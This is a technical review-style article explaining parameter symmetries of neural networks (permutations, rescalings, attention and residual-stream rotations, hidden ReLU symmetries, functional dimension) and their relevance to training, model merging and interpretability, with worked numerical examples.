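# Symmetries and conserved quantities in trained neural networks, and their use in interpretability

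## Changes to the weights that leave a network's function unchanged

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. In almost every architecture, many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same function. A parameter symmetry is an invertible change to the weights that turns every setting into an equivalent one. The simplest example is relabelling neurons. Swapping two hidden neurons together with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the output for any input. Mathematicians have studied these symmetries since about 1990, at first to find out how far a network's function determines its weights. The symmetries are now also relevant to training, to merging and compressing models, and to interpretability, the attempt to explain in human terms what a trained network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter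 Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the field and catalogues the known symmetries by architecture.

### Layers, training and attention

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Neurons that read the same inputs side by side form a layer, and one matrix holds all their weights. A network with a single hidden layer computes

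$$f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2,$$

where $W_1$ holds the weights into the hidden neurons, $W_2$ the weights out of them, $b_1$ and $b_2$ the biases, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Deeper networks repeat the pattern.

Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. The gradient contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

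Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps one vector for each token position. These vectors form the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Feed-forward layers have the two-matrix form just given and work on each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position it can draw on. The inner product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The head sums the value vectors, each multiplied by its share, then multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

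### One neuron with two weights

A single ReLU neuron with incoming weight $w=2$, outgoing weight $v=2$ and no biases computes $2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, which is $4x$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one gives $w=4$ and $v=1$. The neuron then computes $1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(4x)$, which is the same function, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the two pairs of weights.

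Any pair of weights $(2c,\,2/c)$ with $c>0$ gives the same function as $(2,2)$. The factor $c$ has to be positive. The pair $(-2,-2)$ also has product 4, but a neuron with those weights responds only to negative inputs.

These rescalings form a group, which is a set of transformations where chaining any two gives another in the set and each can be undone by another in the set. Scaling by 2 and then by 3 is the same as scaling by 6, scaling by 1 changes nothing, and scaling by 1/2 reverses scaling by 2. (The formal definition also requires associativity, which transformations always satisfy.) The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that these rescalings can produce from it. The orbit of $(2,2)$ is the curve $wv=4$ with both weights positive, which is one branch of a hyperbola and includes $(4,1)$ and $(200,\,0.02)$.

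A continuous symmetry like this one has a generator, the direction in which the weights start to move as $c$ moves away from 1. Differentiating $(cw,\,v/c)$ at $c=1$ gives $(w,-v)$, so at $(2,2)$ the generator is $(2,-2)$. The loss is constant along the orbit, so its slope in that direction is zero, and the gradient is perpendicular to the generator. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derive this in *Neural Mechanics* for every differentiable symmetry of the loss, at every point in training. For a single training example with input 1 and target 1, and loss $\tfrac12(wv-1)^2$, the gradient is $(wv-1)(v,w)$. At $(2,2)$ the gradient is $(6,6)$, and its dot product with the generator is $6\cdot2-6\cdot2=0$. At $(4,1)$ the gradient is $(3,12)$ and the generator is $(4,-1)$, so the dot product is $12-12=0$.

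Two networks related by a parameter symmetry compute the same function, but they may stop doing so after more training because their gradients can differ. The settings $(2,2)$ and $(4,1)$ are an example. One step of size 0.01 takes $(2,2)$ to $(1.94,\,1.94)$, with product about 3.76, and takes $(4,1)$ to $(3.97,\,0.88)$, with product about 3.49, so the two networks no longer compute the same function.

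A loss symmetry only has to preserve the training loss, not the network's outputs. Every parameter symmetry is a loss symmetry, but the reverse is not true. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a linear network $f(x)=Wx$ whose loss depends on the outputs only through inner products $f(x)^\top f(x')$ between pairs, as in some kinds of self-supervised learning. Replacing $W$ by $gW$, where $g$ is a rotation, preserves every inner product and therefore the loss, but changes practically every output. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that if any two distinct outputs differ in loss for at least one possible label, then a continuous symmetry that preserves the loss on all datasets also preserves the function. Many ordinary losses meet this condition, including squared error.

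### What passes through an activation function

Scaling worked for the ReLU neuron because a positive factor passes straight through it: $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Much of the standard list comes from asking what else passes through. Suppose that applying a matrix $g$ before the activation function has the same effect as applying some matrix $\rho(g)$ after it,

$$\sigma(gz)=\rho(g)\,\sigma(z).$$

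This property is equivariance: transforming the input transforms the output in a matching, predictable way. The next layer can then undo the change, and the replacement

$$W_1\to gW_1,\qquad b_1\to gb_1,\qquad W_2\to W_2\,\rho(g)^{-1}$$

leaves the network's function alone. Zhao and colleagues state the rule in this form. They add that a large network inherits the symmetries of its parts, so each pair of neighbouring layers brings its own set. In formulas, the standard list runs as follows.

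| Component | Change to the weights | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer with one shared activation function | $W_1\to PW_1,\; b_1\to Pb_1,\; W_2\to W_2P^{-1}$ | $P$ reorders the neurons |
| tanh layer | $W_1\to SW_1,\; b_1\to Sb_1,\; W_2\to W_2S$ | $S$ diagonal, entries $+1$ or $-1$ |
| ReLU layer | $W_1\to CW_1,\; b_1\to Cb_1,\; W_2\to W_2C^{-1}$ | $C$ diagonal, entries positive |
| Two linear layers in a row | $W_1\to gW_1,\; b_1\to gb_1,\; W_2\to W_2g^{-1}$ | $g$ any invertible matrix |
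| Weights feeding a normalisation step | $W\to cW,\; b\to cb$ | $c$ any positive number |
| Weights feeding a softmax | add the same vector $a$ to every row of $W$ | $a$ any vector |

Nearly every network has permutation symmetries, because the order of the neurons in a layer doesn't affect the sum that the next layer computes. A layer of $h$ neurons has $h!$ orderings, which is 3,628,800 for only ten neurons. The function tanh is odd, $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, so flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights also leaves the network's function unchanged. Ten tanh neurons then have about 3.7 billion equivalent settings. No continuous path of symmetries connects these settings, so the symmetries have no generator.

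ReLU scaling is continuous, with one free factor per neuron, so a layer of $h$ neurons contributes $h$ directions in which the weights can move without changing the output. Other activation functions need different compensation. If a neuron squares its input, multiplying the input by $c$ multiplies the neuron's output by $c^2$, so the outgoing weights must be divided by $c^2$. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, allows no such rescaling, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists only permutations as symmetries of GELU feed-forward layers. Gated feed-forward layers, which multiply the activated signal by a second, purely linear signal, do allow rescaling. Multiplying a unit's linear branch by any nonzero number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

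When there is no activation function between two layers, replacing $W_1$ with $gW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2g^{-1}$ leaves the network's function unchanged for any invertible $h \times h$ matrix $g$, because $W_2g^{-1}gW_1=W_2W_1$. This is by far the largest set of changes on the list, with $h^2$ continuous dimensions. It also does the most to undermine the idea that a hidden unit means something by itself, because a general invertible matrix replaces every hidden unit with a mixture of all of them. Permutation and scaling only renumber or rescale the neurons, so each one remains recognisable.

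Normalisation allows weights to be rescaled without a compensating change downstream. Batch normalisation, a common step in image networks, subtracts a neuron's mean over the current batch of training data and divides by its standard deviation. If the incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive $c$, the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. Kunin and colleagues note that this holds during training, when the batch supplies the mean and the deviation. RMSNorm, a simpler step used in many language models, divides a vector by its root mean square, and *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) derives the same invariance from the identity $\mathrm{RMS}(\alpha x)=\alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ for positive $\alpha$. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the invariance very slightly inexact. The orbit is a ray from the origin, because the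 function depends only on the direction of the weight vector.

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{c}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. Adding the same vector $a$ to every row of the final weight matrix therefore also leaves them unchanged, since it adds $a^\top x$ to every logit, where $x$ is the final layer's input. This is a parameter symmetry if the network's output is defined as the probabilities, but only a loss symmetry if the output is defined as the logits, which change while the loss does not. Anyone who interprets the size of a single logit has to choose between these definitions.

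Such a list of symmetries is complete if the network's function determines its weights up to those symmetries, a property called identifiability. Tanh networks have this property under known conditions, and Zhao and colleagues trace this result to work from the early 1990s. At some weight settings, however, ReLU networks have hidden symmetries that are not on the list.

### Symmetries of transformers

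Every attention head contains two places where one matrix multiplies another with nothing in between. Let the query be $q=W_Qx$ and the key $k=W_Ky$, where $x$ and $y$ are the residual-stream vectors at two positions. The head uses them only through the score

$$q^\top k=x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,y.$$

For any invertible matrix $\Lambda$, replacing $W_Q$ by $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $\Lambda^{-\top}W_K$ (the inverse of the transpose) leaves an attention head's scores unchanged, because the two factors cancel in the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. The value and output matrices act only through the product $W_OW_V$, so $W_V\to TW_V$ and $W_O\to W_OT^{-1}$ also changes nothing for any invertible matrix $T$. In a head with 128 dimensions, each of these two families of changes has $128^2=16{,}384$ continuous dimensions. The heads can also be reordered, since the layer adds up their outputs.

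For plain attention, reordering the heads and applying two invertible matrices per head are essentially the only weight changes that leave the function unchanged. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem showing this. If two attention layers compute the same function, all their matrices have full rank, and no two heads in a layer share the same query-key product, then these changes turn one layer into the other. Weights that violate the rank or distinct-product condition occupy a negligible part of weight space. What a head does therefore depends on the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_OW_V$, and many different choices of the four separate matrices give the same products.

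Many current models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. The heads in a group must therefore share the same $\Lambda$ and the same $T$. A layer with 32 query heads in 8 groups has 8 pairs of $\Lambda$ and $T$ that can be chosen freely, while ordinary attention with 32 heads has 32. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that, near typical weights, the changes made with these matrices account for all equivalent settings of the weights.

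Position encoding matters more. Attention by itself has no information about word order, and the original transformer supplied it by adding a position-dependent vector to the input. That happens before the head does anything, so the symmetries stay as they were. Rotary position encoding, now the usual choice in language models, instead splits each query and key into two-dimensional planes and rotates every plane by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each plane. The score between positions $t$ and $s$ becomes

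$$x^\top W_Q^\top R_{s-t}\,W_K\,y,$$

where $R_{s-t}$ is the combined rotation for that distance. Now something stands between the two matrices, and $\Lambda$ no longer cancels for free.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which changes still preserve the attention scores. If $\Lambda$ multiplies the query matrix and $\Lambda'$ the key matrix, the scores stay the same only if $\Lambda^\top R_\tau\Lambda'=R_\tau$ for every distance $\tau$. At distance zero, $R_0$ is the identity, which forces $\Lambda'=\Lambda^{-\top}$ as before. $\Lambda^{-\top}$ must then commute with every $R_\tau$. When all the planes turn at different speeds, the only matrices that commute with every $R_\tau$ rotate and scale each plane separately. A query plane can be rotated by any angle if the matching key plane is rotated by the same angle, and it can be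 stretched if the key plane is shrunk to match. Mixing two planes would scramble the position signal. This leaves two free numbers per plane, or 128 dimensions for a 128-dimensional head, down from 16,384.

Tran and colleagues prove the harder half, that no other changes preserve the function under similar genericity conditions, while the value and output matrices keep their full freedom because no rotation is applied between them. They also claim that rotary attention represents a strictly larger class of functions, since fewer of its weight settings are redundant. The count shows that more of the weights' dimensions go into distinct functions, but not that the new class contains the old one. Generally it doesn't, because attention that rotates every plane cannot represent a full-rank head whose scores ignore distance.

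Some models also normalise queries and keys with learned scale factors before the rotation. *WUSH-KV* (2026), a paper on compressing stored keys and values, finds that for typical learned scales the only matrices that still leave the network's function unchanged are sign flips, one per rotary plane. Query and key vectors are therefore far more arbitrary in some models than in other, similar-looking ones, so one has to check the architecture before calling a coordinate meaningless.

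The residual stream allows one more change, and it involves the whole model at once. Let $U$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, which leaves lengths alone. RMSNorm without learned scales divides a vector by a number that depends only on its length, so $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Ux)=U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can then rotate the entire stream. With vectors written as columns, the recipe is

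$$e\to Ue,\quad W_{\text{in}}\to W_{\text{in}}U^\top,\quad W_{\text{out}}\to UW_{\text{out}},\quad b_{\text{out}}\to Ub_{\text{out}},\quad W_{\text{head}}\to W_{\text{head}}U^\top$$

for every token embedding $e$, every matrix that reads from the stream, every matrix and bias that writes to it, and the final matrix that produces the logits. The embeddings enter already rotated. Each reading matrix undoes the rotation, so attention and feed-forward layers receive exactly the numbers they received before, and each writing matrix rotates the result again before adding it back. A sum of rotated vectors is the rotated sum, and the last matrix removes the rotation for good. Because every layer adds into the same stream, the same $U$ has to serve the embeddings, all the layers and the output head, a coupling that *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, puts at the centre of its analysis. For a stream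 of width 4,096 the rotations have about 8.4 million dimensions.

Real models usually need some preparation before the residual stream can be rotated freely. RMSNorm commonly comes with a learned scale for each coordinate, which singles out coordinates, but one can multiply the scales into the matrices that read the result. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this gives the all-ones direction a special status, and an arbitrary rotation no longer commutes with the step. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the embeddings and the matrices that write to the stream, which leaves an equivalent RMSNorm network that one can rotate freely. They used the rotation for compression, turning the stream until its least important directions lined up with coordinates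 and then deleting those coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B, an open language model from Meta, and kept 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples.

### What symmetry could do for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out which internal parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what those parts represent. Some read the weights directly. Others study the hidden activations by training probes (simple classifiers that test whether a property can be read off the activations), steering the model by adding a vector to its activations, or learning a dictionary that splits each activation vector into a few recurring features. Yao and colleagues argue that the symmetries of the architecture constrain all such work. If a change to the weights preserves the network's function but alters a measured quantity, that quantity depends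 on the particular choice of weights and cannot support a claim about the model by itself.

The most direct use of symmetry is to remove irrelevant detail from the weights. If two networks differ only by a permutation and some rescaling, an explanation of one also explains the other. One way to test how much of the difference between real networks can be removed like this is to train two networks separately, transform one by its symmetries until it lines up with the other, and then average their weights. Without alignment, the average usually performs badly. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) adds rotations inside attention heads to the permutations that earlier methods used. Theus and colleagues also fit a rotation of the residual stream, and report the first straight-line paths between independently trained GPT-2 models along which the loss rises little or not at all.

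Tran and colleagues had less success on large datasets. They matched the heads, then fitted the allowed matrices inside each one. When they retrained only the first attention layer, the aligned versions joined up reliably. When they retrained all the attention and feed-forward layers, the aligned versions joined up only on small datasets, and never on ImageNet, WikiText-103 or the other large benchmarks. The two teams searched over different symmetries and, as Tran and colleagues note, a failed search does not prove that no alignment exists. Still, it would be rash to assume that two large models trained on the same data differ only by a symmetry.

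Symmetry could also help explain which solution training reaches. Many weight settings fit the training data, and in the one-neuron example two equivalent starting points drifted apart after one step. Gradient flow is the idealised process that gradient descent approaches as its step size goes to zero. Under gradient flow, some functions of the weights, called conserved quantities, keep their starting value whatever the dataset, and $w^2-v^2$ in the one-neuron example is one of them. The idea is inspired by Noether's theorem in physics, which is roughly that every continuous symmetry of a physical system brings a conservation law. The analogy is loose, since Nguyen and Montúfar exhibit a small linear network with four independent symmetries and only three conserved quantities. Conserved quantities interest interpretability researchers because they link the trained network to its initial weights.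 Some of what a researcher finds in a trained model might then be left over from initialisation and unrelated to the task.

The remaining hope is that symmetry reveals regularities in the learned function. An image classifier may respond alike to a picture and its mirror image, or a network trained on arithmetic may treat all the numbers on a cycle in the same way. These learned symmetries concern what happens when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. They usually come from the data, although a designer can also build them in. Permutation and rescaling symmetries hold for a network with random weights just as well as for a trained one, so they cannot by themselves show what the network has learned. Learned symmetries don't have this limitation, but they can't be read off the architecture either, so researchers have to measure whether, and how closely, they hold in each trained network.

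## Symmetries that appear only in some trained networks, and how to detect them

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, the standard list is complete at almost every weight setting. Sussmann proved this in *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map* (1992). The exceptions are settings with a redundant neuron. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates Sussmann's conditions for a network with one input and $h$ hidden neurons,

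$$f(x)=d+\sum_{i=1}^{h}a_i\tanh(b_ix+c_i).$$

The network has a redundant neuron exactly when at least one of these holds:

- some $a_i=0$, so the neuron's output goes nowhere;
- some $b_i=0$, so the neuron outputs a constant;
- two neurons have the same $(b,c)$;
- two neurons have opposite $(b,c)$, so one outputs minus what the other does.

In each of these four cases, a smaller network computes the same function. If none of the four cases applies, no smaller network computes that function, and every other network of the same size that computes it has the same neurons, except that their order and signs may differ.

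The theorem relies on linear independence. If a collection of curves $\tanh(bx+c)$ has every $b\neq0$ and no two curves equal or opposite, then a weighted sum of them is constant only when all the weights are zero. When two networks compute the same function, their difference is zero everywhere, so each neuron in one network must cancel against a neuron in the other that is identical up to sign.

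In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel (1993) extended uniqueness to tanh networks with several hidden layers. They assumed that the biases within a layer are nonzero and differ in absolute value, that no weight is zero, and that the ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron is never a fraction with a denominator below a certain bound. Randomly drawn weights and biases satisfy these conditions with probability one.

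Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that if the input and every hidden layer of a ReLU network have width at least two, there is an open region of weight space in which the function determines the weights up to permutation and positive scaling. They also construct open regions where it does not, even though no neuron can be removed. Both kinds of region have positive volume, so random weights can land in either, whereas for tanh networks the exceptions have probability zero. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) traces this difference to additional ReLU symmetries that span at least three layers. In tanh networks, the single identity $\tanh(t)=-\tanh(-t)$ generates all the redundancy, one layer at a time.

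### Neurons and weights with room to move

A ReLU neuron is dead if its input is never positive. From the second hidden layer on, this happens whenever all its incoming weights and its bias are negative, because the activations it receives are zero or more. A dead neuron's outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output, and its incoming weights can also change as long as the neuron stays dead.

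If a neuron's inputs are ReLU outputs and its incoming weights and bias are all positive, the neuron is always active and its own ReLU does nothing. Several such neurons in one layer behave like a linear layer, so one can mix them with an invertible matrix, provided that their weights stay positive, and undo the mixing in the next layer. One can also raise the bias of such a neuron and adjust the next layer's biases to compensate. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that, in the typical case, $p$ always-active neurons add $p^2$ continuous dimensions of symmetry on top of the usual rescaling.

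Duplicate neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, so only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the network's output. For example, outgoing weights of 3 and 1 can become 2 and 2 without changing the output. If the outgoing weights sum to zero, as with 3 and $-3$, the pair contributes nothing, and its incoming weights can take any values as long as they stay the same for both neurons. This also holds for larger groups of duplicates whose outgoing weights sum to zero.

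In tanh networks, this redundancy connects weight settings that would otherwise be isolated. Suppose one neuron is blank, with all its weights zero. One can give it the incoming weights of another neuron, which has no effect while its outgoing weight is zero, then shift the outgoing weight across, keeping the sum fixed, and then set the other neuron's weights to zero. Using a blank neuron as temporary storage in this way, one can swap any two neurons along a continuous path without changing the function. Farrugia-Roberts proves that a path of straight segments connects any two equivalent settings of a network with a redundant neuron, and that seven segments are enough if at least half the hidden neurons are unnecessary. Random weights almost never have exact redundancies of this kind, but he points out that training is not a random draw and may favour such settings because they are simple.

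A group of ReLU neurons can also reverse direction together. The relevant identity is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$: reversing a neuron changes its output only by a linear term, and the linear terms of several neurons may cancel. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives the example

$$\begin{aligned}&\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-1)-6\\&=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2+2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1)-10.\end{aligned}$$

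The left side minus the right is $(x_1+x_2-2)+(-x_1-1)+(-x_2-1)+4=0$. Each of the three neurons now fires on the opposite half of the input space, but the function is the same. Ramakrishnan proves that in networks with one hidden layer, this identity is the only source of symmetry apart from the standard symmetries and redundancies such as dead or duplicate neurons. This symmetry requires a coincidence, because the neurons' incoming weights, multiplied by their outgoing weights, must sum to zero over the group.

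The example also contradicts a lemma in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023), which gave geometric conditions meant to exclude every hidden symmetry. Ramakrishnan's network meets those conditions but still has a hidden symmetry. The paper used the lemma to support a theorem that every architecture with no layer narrower than the input has some weight settings without hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar's later theorem covers nearly all of those architectures, as well as others.

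If two neurons in neighbouring layers never fire on the same input, the weight between them has no effect, even if both neurons do useful work. Grigsby and colleagues list this as one of four mechanisms for hidden symmetries in deep networks, along with dead neurons. In the third, a later ReLU removes detail that earlier layers produced. In the fourth, the activations reaching a layer lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, so a neuron's weights can change in directions outside that subspace without effect.

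### A hidden symmetry that spans three layers

The symmetry that Gegenfurtner and colleagues found does not require dead or duplicate neurons. Their networks have two hidden layers. The boundary of a first-layer neuron is the set of inputs at which it switches on. They say the second hidden layer hides the boundary of neuron $j$ if every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from $j$, weights of zero or less from all other first-layer neurons, and a bias of zero or less.

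A small case shows the mechanism. Let the first layer compute $a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and let the second compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1-a_2-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{ReLU}(2a_1-a_2-4).$$

1. Both second-layer neurons are silent until $a_1$ exceeds 1. By then $x_1$ is well past zero, so nothing after the second layer depends on where exactly neuron 1 switched on.
2. Raise the bias of neuron 1 by 1, so that $a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)$. Wherever $x_1$ is positive, $a_1$ is now larger by exactly 1.
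3. Lower each second-layer bias by its weight from neuron 1, from $-1$ to $-2$ and from $-4$ to $-6$. For positive $x_1$ the two changes cancel.
4. For $x_1$ between $-1$ and 0, neuron 1 now fires where it was silent before. Its output is less than 1, too little to overcome the new biases, so the second layer stays silent as before.

One can add any $t \ge -1$ to the bias of neuron $j$ and reduce each second-layer bias by $t$ times the corresponding weight from $j$, as long as every second-layer bias stays at or below zero. This symmetry is continuous, and it exists throughout a region of weight space because small changes to nonzero weights do not alter their signs.

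If the second hidden layer has only one neuron, there are discrete symmetries as well. For example, if that neuron is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1-a_2-1)$, the network computes the same function when the first layer changes from $a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ to $a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$. At $(3,1)$ the original network gives $3-1-1=1$ and the new one $2-0-1=1$. At $(3,-1)$ they give $3-0-1=2$ and $4-1-1=2$. The general proof again uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$. This complicates interpreting neurons one at a time, since neuron 1 measures $x_1$ in one network and $x_1-x_2$ in the other, even though both networks compute the same function.

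For networks whose first hidden layer has at least two neurons and is no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner and colleagues turn these results into a test that only requires the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. With generic weights, the function fails to determine the weights exactly when

- some second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and bias (it is dead),
- some second-layer neuron has only positive ones (it is always active), or
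- the weights from one first-layer neuron are all positive and everything else in the layer, biases included, is negative (the hiding pattern).

The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two such networks compute the same function. In deeper networks, checking each pair of neighbouring layers can miss a symmetry. The paper constructs a three-layer example in which the function computed by each neighbouring pair determines that pair's weights, but the function computed by all three layers does not determine the weights of the whole network.

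### Counting flat directions with the Jacobian

Trained networks are usually too big for such geometry. A cruder method, which works on any network with differentiable outputs, is to compute the derivative of every output with respect to every weight at a chosen set of inputs. These derivatives form the Jacobian matrix, which has one column per weight and one row per output at each input. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the outputs on those inputs. The number of weights minus the rank is the number of independent flat directions, in which those outputs do not change to first order. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, define the functional dimension of a weight setting as the largest rank that any finite set of inputs gives.

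Because of rescaling, the functional dimension of a ReLU network is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. Grillo and Montúfar prove that nearly every architecture reaches this maximum for some choice of weights and biases.

Consider two ReLU neurons with one input and six weights (counting biases):

$$f(x)=v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+b_1)+v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x+b_2).$$

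The derivatives with respect to $w_i$, $b_i$ and $v_i$ are $v_ix$, $v_i$ and $w_ix+b_i$ where neuron $i$ is active, and zero elsewhere. The derivative with respect to $v_i$ is a combination of the other two, so each neuron adds at most 2 to the rank. If the neurons switch on at different points, the rank is 4, and the two missing dimensions correspond to the two rescalings.

Setting all six weights to 1 makes the neurons duplicates, so that $f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$. Both neurons fire on the same inputs, where every column of the Jacobian is a linear combination of $x$ and 1. The rank therefore falls to 2, which leaves four flat directions.

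Only three of the four dimensions leave the function unchanged on all inputs. The function has a single breakpoint, at $x=-1$, where its slope jumps by 2. For weights near these, each neuron produces a breakpoint at $-b_i/w_i$, so the function stays the same only if both breakpoints stay at $-1$ and their jumps add up to 2. This gives three equations, $b_1=w_1$, $b_2=w_2$ and $v_1w_1+v_2w_2=2$, for six weights. Two of the three remaining dimensions are the rescalings, and the third shifts outgoing weight from one neuron to the other.

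The fourth flat direction moves the breakpoints apart. Let $b_1=1+s$ and $b_2=1-s$ for a small positive $s$. To the right of both breakpoints the sum is still $(x+1+s)+(x+1-s)=2x+2$, and to the left of both it is still zero. Between them, the output changes by at most $s$. On a dataset with inputs $-2$, 0 and 1, the outputs stay exactly the same for every $s$ up to 1, because no breakpoint crosses a data point. With $s=0.5$, for example, they are still 0, 2 and 4, although the output at $x=-1$ rises from 0 to 0.5. So all four flat directions are exact on the dataset, where only the slope and intercept of the active part have to stay fixed.

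Two weight settings that compute the same function can have different ranks. Give neuron 1 the weights $w=1$, $b=1$, $v=2$, and neuron 2 the weights $w=1$, $b=5$, $v=0$. The function is again $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, but raising $v_2$ from zero would now add a breakpoint at $-5$, so the rank is 3. Grigsby, Lindsey and co-authors noted this kind of variation in 2022. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that permutation and rescaling preserve the rank. The Jacobian also does not detect discrete symmetries. A network can have full rank and still admit Ramakrishnan's reversal, since no small change of weights leads from one version to the other.

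### How often hidden symmetries occur

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick used the rank to estimate how common hidden symmetries are in random networks. For each architecture, they drew 5,000 weight settings from a standard initialisation, with very small biases. They evaluated the Jacobian at normally distributed random inputs, using 100 times as many inputs as the largest possible rank. In the main experiment, the input and all hidden layers had the same width, and there was one output. Depth counts weight layers, so a network of depth 4 has three hidden layers. The table gives the share of networks that have the maximum functional dimension and therefore no continuous hidden symmetry.

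| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Depth had a much larger effect than width. When they held the input at 5 dimensions and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly. They tentatively suggest that depth makes dead neurons and flattened detail more likely, while more input dimensions make the boundaries of neurons in neighbouring layers more likely to cross. The rank at a finite set of inputs can only underestimate the functional dimension, so the true shares could be somewhat higher, although they checked that their conclusions did not depend on the number of inputs.

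For two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues calculate bounds instead of sampling. If the first hidden layer has $n_1$ neurons, with $n_1$ no larger than the number of inputs, and the second has $n_2$, the share of weight settings that the function determines is at least $1-n_2\,2^{-n_1}-n_1\,2^{-n_1n_2}$ and at most $(1-2^{-(n_1+1)})^{n_2}$, measured by volume in a ball around zero. This gives between 62% and 82% with three neurons in each layer, and between 99.0% and 99.5% with ten. The share for three hidden layers of ten is 48%, which suggests that one more layer can lower it substantially, though the two calculations use different distributions for the biases.

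All these networks are untrained. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* computed the rank on the training and test samples throughout training and found that it correlates with the complexity of the learning task. This is better evidence that flatness is related to what a network learns. However, the rank is a single count for the whole network and does not identify which neurons are responsible.

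### Symmetries that depend on the data

The fourth direction in the two-neuron example is only a symmetry of the loss on one dataset. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Ganev and colleagues, 2022) constructs such symmetries for almost any activation function. With common activation functions, few matrices applied before the activation can be offset by a fixed matrix applied after it, and with the usual sigmoid no continuous family can. Many more transformations preserve the loss if the compensating change may depend on the data.

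Linear algebra explains why. Let $X$ hold $k$ data points as columns, $V$ the weights into a layer of $h$ neurons, and $U$ the weights out of it. Replace $V$ by $gV$ for some invertible matrix $g$. The hidden activations on the data change from $H=\sigma(VX)$ to $H'=\sigma(gVX)$. The replacement

$$U'=U+U(H-H')H'^{+},$$

where $H'^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $H'$, then gives $U'H'=UH$, provided that the $k$ columns of $H'$ are linearly independent. The outputs on all $k$ points are the same as before, and on other inputs they generally differ.

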